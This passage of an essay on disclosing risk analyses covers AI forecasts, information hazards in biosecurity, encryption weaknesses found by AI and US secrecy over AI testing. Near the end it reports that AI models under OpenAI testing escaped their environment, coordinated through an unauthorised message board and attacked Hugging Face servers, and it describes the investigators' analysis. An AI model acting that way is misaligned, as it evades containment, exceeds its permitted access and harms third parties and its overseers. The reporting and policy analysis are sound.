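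The group also compared its scenario with events. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In the spring Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

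By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, they noted, and people strongly disagreed about whether the doublings in time horizon would speed up. These had been two of the weakest points in the original model. They added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI was speeding up programmers' work.

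Then the forecast moved back towards 2027. METR had spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and it guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

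On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model forecast from August had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is harder to reach than automating coding, since a company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system. They looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

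The August model was public, readers could run it, and its authors had revised it after more than a year of criticism. It still gave very low odds to what METR then reported. If the new forecast is right, the original model will have been closer to the truth than the improved version that replaced it. The original's curve would still be badly justified, since a forecaster can reach the right date for bad reasons. But correcting a model's faults does not necessarily make its results more accurate, particularly if two errors had been cancelling each other out.

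The new forecast also depends on evidence that outsiders cannot fully check. METR judged that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR's estimate of the change in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI still accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI could be anything from 1.08 to about 2.5 times, and outsiders have little basis for choosing a value within that range.

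### Who reads the code?

Publication helps only if people obtain the code, get it to run and understand it. Victoria Stodden and colleagues tested the first two steps in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018). They took 204 papers from the journal *Science*, which required authors to share data and code with readers. They could obtain the materials for 44 per cent of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26 per cent.

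Code that is already online often fails too. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Ana Trisovic and colleagues ran more than 9,000 files from a public archive at Harvard, all written in R, a language popular with statisticians. About 74 per cent failed with an error on the first attempt, and 56 per cent still did after an automatic clean-up of common problems. These surveys covered many fields, so failure rates for catastrophic-risk models could be higher or lower. Running without an error is also a low standard, which the *AI 2027* code met.

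Few people look closely at published code, even when it is famous and runs. *AI 2027* said that hundreds of people had reviewed its text, though some saw only parts of it. In *The practical value of flawed models*, one person who explored the code admits missing many of the faults that titotal found, despite distrusting the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero. The program was short, and its subject fascinates programmers. A long program about crop failures or laboratory accidents would probably attract fewer readers.

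Openness also helps people who want to discredit a result. They need only one bug, which they can publicise in an afternoon, while the researchers may need weeks to show that it makes no difference to the result. Opponents of the lockdown could truthfully say that CovidSim had produced different results from the same inputs, and few members of the public could tell how small the differences were. Researchers who expect such attacks have a reason to keep their code private, but Imperial's experience suggests that secrecy is a poor defence. The delay in releasing the code gave critics a second complaint, and the independent check that answered the first became possible only after the release.

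Someone also has to review the model. The US government paid $450,000 for the outside review of its bioterrorism assessment, whereas titotal wrote a critique in spare time and received a $500 reward afterward.

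## Which parts of a risk analysis are dangerous to publish?

Nobody could use the code of CovidSim or *AI 2027* to hurt people, so publishing it risked little more than embarrassment. A model of a bioterrorist attack may contain details that would help someone carry one out. Keeping the whole model secret would protect those details, but it would also hide any mistakes in the harmless parts.

### Four ways true information can do harm

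*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) lists six ways that true information can be conveyed and dozens of harms that may follow, from a stronger enemy to a spoiled story. It does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, so it works better as a checklist than as a guide to what to publish. Four of the six ways matter most for risk analysis.

Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, create a data hazard. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details, and this is called an idea hazard. A capable state that learns that a fission reaction can power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and if it sees somebody else's bomb explode, it also learns that the effort can succeed.

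An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. Attackers have many options to consider, and defenders who publish their worst fears help them choose. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) instead uses the al-Qaeda programme to illustrate a data hazard, because the programme's leader had copied methods from scientific journals. Both accounts may be right. Al-Qaeda never carried out the large-scale attack it planned.

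Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices somebody hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

The fourth type, a signalling hazard, comes from what an action reveals about whoever takes it. For example, able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because working on it could damage their reputations. If a government suddenly raises a threat estimate, others may infer that it has an informer.

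The invented bioterrorism model shows where these hazards arise. It multiplies a 0.2 chance of an attempt, a 0.1 chance of obtaining the pathogen and a 0.05 chance that the release works. The question it addresses is at most an attention hazard, and a weak one if newspapers have discussed the pathogen for years. Its structure reveals almost nothing, since any attacker knows that an attack requires a pathogen and a release. A structure that included an unfamiliar route to mass casualties would be an idea hazard.

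The parameters show attackers which step is hardest. The figure of 0.05 alone mainly draws attention to the release step, but the reasons behind it could be a serious data hazard because they explain what goes wrong. The underlying laboratory results and case files are usually the most dangerous component. Code that only multiplies three numbers is harmless, but a program that simulates how an agent spreads through a city could help an attacker compare plans.

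Some results of a risk analysis are more dangerous to publish than others. The 2006 US bioterrorism assessment ranked 28 agents by expected deaths, which might help an attacker choose between them. The total for all 28 would not have helped with that choice, so it would have been safer to publish. Yet the analysts gave their cleared readers the ranking and left out the total.

### Who would use the information?

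Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of a fact depends on who might learn it, so openness and secrecy shouldn't be treated as two ends of a single scale. A state with laboratories and trained staff could exploit a discovery that would be useless to a lone terrorist. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing an easy discovery does little harm, since they probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy discovery may be worth keeping secret, because some of them would never make it themselves.

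They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is more dangerous if attackers already have the others, and the most dangerous piece is the hardest to find, which may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. The danger can grow with time, as when a cheaper technique makes it possible to use a genetic sequence that was harmless when published. When the danger is uncertain, they recommend caution, since underestimating it would usually do more harm than overestimating it.

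Research can cause harm by accident. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* describes accidents at three laboratories in 2003 and 2004 that infected six people with the SARS virus. Publishing a risky method may lead more laboratories to try it, which increases the chance of an accident. But scientists may also perform a dangerous experiment because they do not know that it is dangerous.

Both concerns arose in 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that the new version killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that somebody could make smallpox resistant to vaccines in a similar way. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another team might otherwise make the same discovery with a more dangerous virus and no warning. Some experts later credited the paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs.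 Lewis and colleagues do not say whether publication was right, but they argue that the case for it had to be very strong because the worst outcome was a threat to civilisation.

Withholding information can also delay the correction of a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They therefore withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution if the finding was correct, but it also made the finding harder to check.

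### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often hold the same dangerous information, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too much disclosure even if everyone means well. The person most optimistic about the consequences effectively makes the decision, and that person is more likely than the others to be wrong.

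In the simplest version, *n* people hold information that nobody should publish, and each independently makes the mistake of publishing it with probability *p*. The chance that one person holds back is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that somebody publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person who holds a piece of information independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that it is published is 5 per cent with one holder, about 40 per cent with ten and about 92 per cent with fifty.

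Holders of the same information rarely decide independently, because they read the same journals and ask the same colleagues for advice. If they always made the same decision, the chance that at least one published by mistake would stay at 5 per cent however many there were. For an intermediate case, suppose that nine times out of ten the danger is obvious and nobody publishes. The tenth time, the evidence misleads everyone, and each holder separately has an even chance of publishing. Each still makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten publishes is about 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if they decided independently.

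Letting the group decide prevents fewer mistakes when its members' errors are correlated. If ten independent holders publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a mistake falls to about 3 in a million. With the correlated errors it is almost 4 per cent, because evidence that misleads one member tends to mislead the rest. A committee therefore gains more from a member who has different evidence than from another who has read the same papers.

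A similar problem occurs when anyone can block publication. Suppose a public warning draws on secrets from ten agencies, and all ten must agree to release it. If each wrongly objects 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a useful warning has about a 40 per cent chance of being blocked. The unilateralist's curse therefore supports deciding together, but not secrecy in itself.

### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders more?

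Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publication does more to help people who want to cause harm or those trying to prevent it. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on how much effort to find a solution it would attract, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to get to everyone who needs it.

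Software and biology often differ on the last two points. A software company can sometimes write a patch in days and send it to millions of computers, whereas a vaccine may take years to develop, and health services then have to deliver it.

To see why this matters, let D be the time defenders need to develop and spread a fix, and let A be the time attackers would need to find the weakness on their own. Assume that attackers can exploit the weakness as soon as they know about it, and that defenders who get no warning start work only after the first attack.

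| Who learns of the weakness now | How long attackers can exploit it |
|---|---|
| Everyone | D, starting now |
| Nobody else | D, starting after a delay of A |
| Defenders only | D − A, or no time at all if A is longer than D |

If a software fix takes one month and attackers would need a year to find the flaw, publication exposes users for a month, while a private warning lets the company fix the flaw before attackers find it. If a vaccine takes 60 months and attackers would need 36 to find the weakness themselves, a private warning cuts the exposure from 60 months to 24. Complete secrecy only postpones the danger, unless attackers would never have found the weakness or defenders find it first.

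The calculation favours private warnings, but it assumes that defenders work equally fast in private. The botulinum case suggests that they may not. If the vaccine took 100 months instead of 60 because access was restricted, attackers would have 64 months to exploit the weakness, slightly longer than if everyone had known from the start. Private warnings may also leak, and defenders without the right contacts may never receive one.

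Openness is not always the safer choice, even for software. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that publishing ordinary software has mostly helped defenders, but they expect the balance to shift for very capable AI models. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards or train it to do something dangerous, flaws are often difficult to fix, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A published risk analysis is just as hard to recall, which is a reason to start with less detail and add more later if defenders can wait.

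### The dispute over the bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The virus rarely infects people, but Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures showing that 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections since 2003 had died.

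The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, because it considered the possible harm from misuse unusually great.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health agencies monitor flu in birds. The board also noted that international cooperation against influenza depends on countries sharing information freely. Both papers came out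 within about three months.

The board first recommended publishing the results without the data, much as an agency might announce a risk estimate without its sources. But flu researchers and health agencies in many countries had a legitimate use for the details, and there was no working system for giving the details only to them, like the one researchers later set up for a study of protein screening. The Dutch government tried to use export controls, which critics considered unsuitable for biological research.

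The board also became involved very late, after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described the work in public. According to Lewis and colleagues, a heated public dispute at that stage about whether to publish can draw attention to the information, and attackers can learn from it which approaches experts fear most. They recommend deciding how to handle dangerous results before starting the research. The US government later began reviewing some proposed experiments before funding them.

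The two votes did not settle whether publication was right. Supporters pointed out that all the mutations already existed in wild viruses, though not together in one strain, so surveillance teams needed to know what to look for. Opponents thought the published sequences would make an attack much easier. The lack of an attack since is weak evidence for either side, because an attack was unlikely in any given year even if the opponents were right.

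### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice over weaknesses in encryption, but they involved the government before going public. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

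The public therefore received a vague result and some advice. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical and not an immediate threat, and urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

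There was good reason to withhold the methods. Organisations need years to replace encryption, so D is long, and publication would have reduced A to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing theirs several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

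Anthropic has published other weaknesses in full. In July 2026 it described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there were no users to protect while engineers prepared a fix.

On 30 November it also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers soon concluded that this research posed no practical threat. They could not assess the withheld findings, so the public had to rely on assurances from the companies and the government that the danger was not immediate.

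### When secrecy leaves defenders in the dark

Rumours spread quickly because the public had little evidence against which to check the warnings. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that people speculated online that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged and that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. OpenAI and Anthropic issued their statement partly to calm these fears.

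Writing the day before that statement, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that panic could cause rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can bring down important systems. NIST, the US standards agency, had published a short notice that named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings. As Soghoian understood it, experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet.

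The secret was also leaking through the NSA's guidance, which listed encryption methods to remove. One software engineer used the list to guess which algorithm was affected. Nobody has confirmed the guess, but attackers can read the same list. Advice specific enough to be useful will often reveal something about the finding behind it, just as publishing a model's result can reveal a missing parameter.

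Early warnings are especially valuable for encryption because a later fix cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock it later. If a medical record must stay private for 15 years and an attack becomes practical in ten, a copy stolen today will be readable for the last five years even if the hospital upgrades its encryption next year, and each month of delay exposes more records.

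Secrecy is even harder to defend if attackers already know about the weaknesses. Soghoian raised the possibility that the NSA had found them earlier and kept them secret to exploit them. No public evidence shows that it did, and only people with clearance could know. If a foreign intelligence service had found them, withholding the methods would not protect anyone from that service, though it would still keep the methods from less capable criminals.

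These objections are strong reasons not to stay silent, but weaker reasons to publish the methods. A hospital doesn't need to know how an attack works to replace its encryption. It might not even need the name of the algorithm, if the new standards replace all the suspect ones. The name would help organisations that cannot replace everything at once decide where to start, but it would also narrow attackers' search. The case for confirming the name became stronger once the NSA had hinted at it in its guidance, although an outsider cannot tell how much protection the remaining doubt provides.

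The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research itself, because rivals may make the same discoveries anyway (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that. A country that stops looking for weaknesses also loses the chance to warn its defenders first.

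### A test for each component

RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* sets out a procedure based on some of these considerations. Researchers assess possible information hazards before submitting a proposal, early in the project, and at the end. They score probability and impact on five-point scales, and the combined score determines whether the work can go ahead without restrictions, must leave out sensitive methods or data, or, in rare cases, should stop. An independent body checks their judgements, which gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse.

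Scoring a whole project can still lead to hiding too much, so it makes sense to test the six components separately, comparing each with what attackers already have or could soon find.

| Component | Hold something back if | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Question | It names a promising method of attack that attackers have probably overlooked | A broader question, such as the risk to all water supplies |
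| Structure | A step reveals a new route to serious harm | A version that merges that step with others |
| Parameters | A number, or the reason for it, would help attackers past the hardest step | A range, without the reason |
| Data | Someone could use the records to cause harm or identify a secret source | A description of the type, amount and quality of the evidence |
| Code | An attacker could use the program to choose or improve a plan | The equations, or a version with invented inputs and no dangerous functions |
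| Results | They rank attackers' options or reveal a withheld number | A total, or a range |

If a component fails the test but defenders need it, the authors should look for a way to share it with them privately before withholding it altogether. Someone outside the project should then try to work out the missing parts from everything the authors plan to release and what is already public.

Suppose the agency in the invented bioterrorism model withholds only the 0.05 chance that a release works. It cannot publish the exact result either, because readers could use it to calculate the missing number. If it instead says that the yearly risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, readers can work out only that the number lies between 0.005 and 0.5. This protects the number fairly well, but it also makes errors harder to detect. If the analysts had misplaced a decimal point and the true value was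 0.5, the correct result would be 1 in 100, which is still within the published range, so outside readers would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

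## What happened when the US government stopped publishing its AI tests?

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its results. The centre kept testing. By August the administration had also finished rules for reviewing new AI models before release, but it has since refused to publish them. The encryption weaknesses of December were a narrow set of dangerous findings, whereas here the government withheld the output of a whole programme, including parts that carry little obvious danger.

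### What the centre published before June

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

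Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the centre test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the centre announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before release, and that it had renegotiated the two older ones. No law gave the centre these jobs, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so officials could change them without asking Congress.

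Some of the results reached the public. In late 2024 the American centre and its British counterpart tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published joint reports. In September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluations compared these models with American ones and described security flaws, which helped businesses decide whether to use the DeepSeek models.

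### The executive order and the instruction to stop

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, attributes the order to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit described below, sets out the order's terms. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. In the same 60 days, agencies also had to create a voluntary framework under which developers would ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the government could have access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else. Selected "trusted partners" could then use it before the general public.

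The order did not describe the framework itself as classified. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days for the review.

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. They included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) summarises the Journal's story.

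The order made the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for the new classified tests. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Ted Budd, a senator from North Carolina, noted that the NSA's director decides when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

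The centre also lacked stable leadership. Its director resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The administration had hired and fired a previous director within days in April.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but would not say what was in it. The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

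The public knows little about the framework beyond the outline in the executive order. It does not know which companies take part, how officials choose trusted partners, or what happens when a model does badly in a test. Protect Democracy alleges that the government has shown the framework to selected AI companies.

The administration also said little about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse it launched in July to coordinate the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities. It announced the programme in a short press release that did not identify any participating company, the terms of participation or the law that authorised it. GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to consider renewing them. According to Protect Democracy, it had to do so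 without having seen the programme's rules.

### The lawsuit and the 60 withheld pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. Ten days later the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records by the end of the month. It did not ask for the classified tests or the thresholds that determine which models are covered.

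The government soon sent 132 pages. The AI commentator Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that AI companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

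On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release the records. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's summary of the refusal letter and its index, which Protect Democracy posted online. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the administration declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement.

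| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security secrets. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers privileged government communications, such as legal advice.

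The claim of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because that exemption applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified some or all of the framework later. The executive order on classification lets officials classify a document after somebody has requested it, but only if they consider each document individually and a senior official directs the decision. It is unclear which level of classification the government has in mind, because the letter refers to "grave damage" to national security, while the order uses "serious" damage for Secret and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret.

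Exemption 5 fits the draft order better than the finished framework. It protects officials' discussions before a decision so that they can speak freely, but generally not a policy the government has adopted and now applies. The letter also cites the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, so the government may still have an argument.

The reason for withholding the partners' names is more persuasive. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes, and a company may reasonably want to hide its customers' identities from rivals. Attackers might also target an organisation if they knew it had early access to a powerful model. Neither reason would justify hiding the rules for choosing partners.

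The government pointed to the draft order when asked for the legal authority behind the two programmes. The draft includes discussions with the Justice Department's legal advisers. Legal advice is usually privileged, but the government could name the law it relies on without releasing the advice. The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November. The letter says that no part of any record can reasonably be separated and released, but a judge could decide that the exemptions apply only to some passages and order the agencies to release the rest.

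### Does security justify the silence?

According to the Journal's sources, officials stopped the reports amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Publicly, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

There is a good case for keeping some test questions secret. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous may itself be an information hazard, and developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can solve half the hacking tasks it has never seen, but has memorised the answers to 40 of the 100 tasks in a public test. It will solve those 40 and about half of the other 60, for a score of around 70. An official who relies on that score will think the model is much more capable than it is.

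The case for withholding test results is stronger before an AI model is released. Attackers can't yet test the model themselves, so they could use a detailed report to choose which model to steal or what to try on the first day. After release they can run their own tests, so a report on a model whose weights anyone can download, like DeepSeek's, gives them little they could not find out themselves. A hospital choosing software, however, may not have the staff to test the model. Stopping reports on such models therefore does little to hinder attackers and leaves many users less informed.

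Security is an even weaker reason for hiding the procedure. It is hard to see how an attacker could exploit knowing that a developer must apply 30 days before release, or that a rejected company may appeal. The government could move any sentences of the framework that describe sensitive tests to a classified annex, as its own rules recommend when only a small part of a document is secret.

The government might answer that it needs flexibility while AI models are changing quickly, and that published rules would encourage developers to build models just below the threshold. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the exact threshold secret, but Protect Democracy did not request the threshold. Pausing publication while the government carried out the order was also reasonable in June, but the case for it is less convincing now that the framework is finished.

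### What companies and the public cannot check

Companies outside the programme can't plan for rules they haven't seen. Suppose a small developer intends to release a model on 1 March, but learns on 28 February that the government considers it covered and wants the full 30 days. Waiting would delay the release by a month, and competitors may release something better in that time. The framework is voluntary, so the developer could decline, but it might not want to take the risk after the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

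This objection is weaker for the large AI companies, if they have seen the terms, than for new developers and businesses that don't know whether their suppliers have early access to a model. Protect Democracy has collected statements from several outsiders supporting its case, but it is a critic of the administration, and on its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it accuses officials of retaliating against AI companies in the past.

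Independent researchers can't tell whether the government tests for the failures that worry them most. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The testing organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

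Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's silence. Nobody outside the programme knows whether the government's review would have caught the problem, or whether its requirements conflict with the safeguards OpenAI now plans. The comparison is limited because OpenAI was explaining an accident that was already public, and it chose which investigators to invite. Still, other developers had reports to learn from within about six weeks.

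Secret rules also make it easier to treat companies unequally. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports the nonprofit's concern that the government could influence which models companies release and who may use them. The nonprofit offers no proof in its complaint that officials have applied the framework unfairly, but it argues that outsiders could not find out if they had.

An invented test shows why unfairness would be hard to detect even if everyone knew which models the government had held back. Suppose the government covers any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Two companies each have a model with a 52 per cent chance of solving any given task. Because luck affects the scores, each model has about a 31 per cent chance of falling below 50. The chance that one is covered and the other is not is

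2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.43

or about 43 per cent, although the models are equally capable. The company whose model is covered might suspect that its rival has friends in the White House. With the scores and the rule, it could see that luck was a sufficient explanation. Without them, it can't distinguish luck from favouritism, and an official who did favour the rival could blame the test.

### The centre moves closer to the White House

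By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the plan extended an existing arrangement.

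The Associated Press reported on 8 November that staff at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The story cites two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre had stopped publishing its research. It still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was also serving as acting director.

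Some people told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. But critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress its findings to please the AI industry.

Publication is one of the main defences against this kind of interference. If the centre had continued to publish, readers could have asked why if its warnings became vaguer after October, and other laboratories could have repeated some of its tests. Without publication, the public can't tell whether somebody has softened a finding. The AP contrasted this secrecy with car safety testing, where government engineers crash cars into walls, analyse the damage and publish the data.

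The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre but pointed to other work, including a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from his science advisers. In September the president asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they do.

### How Britain's institute shares its tests

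The UK AI Security Institute does much the same work as the American centre but publishes more of it. According to ABC News, the American centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, which would be roughly $80 million. This difference may explain why Britain can produce more reports, but not why the United States stopped publishing the ones it had.

The British institute publishes its findings and also Inspect, the software it uses to run tests. Inspect gives an AI model a set of tasks, lets it use tools such as a web browser when a task requires them, and scores the answers. Anyone may download, examine and change the code, but the institute keeps some of the tests private.

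Of the six components of a risk analysis, Britain publishes the code and many of the results but withholds some of the data. A university that wants to check a finding about hacking can write its own tasks and run them in Inspect. If it gets a similar result, it has replicated the finding. But it cannot reproduce a score from a private test or tell whether its tasks were too easy.

Readers still have to trust the British institute, which belongs to a government department, chooses what to publish, and depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. A company might refuse future access after an embarrassing report, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. But Britain's example is good evidence that a government can protect sensitive tests without withdrawing everything else.

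### What the bills in Congress would make public

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft law, the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reports that the draft would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to establish public frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. It also included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

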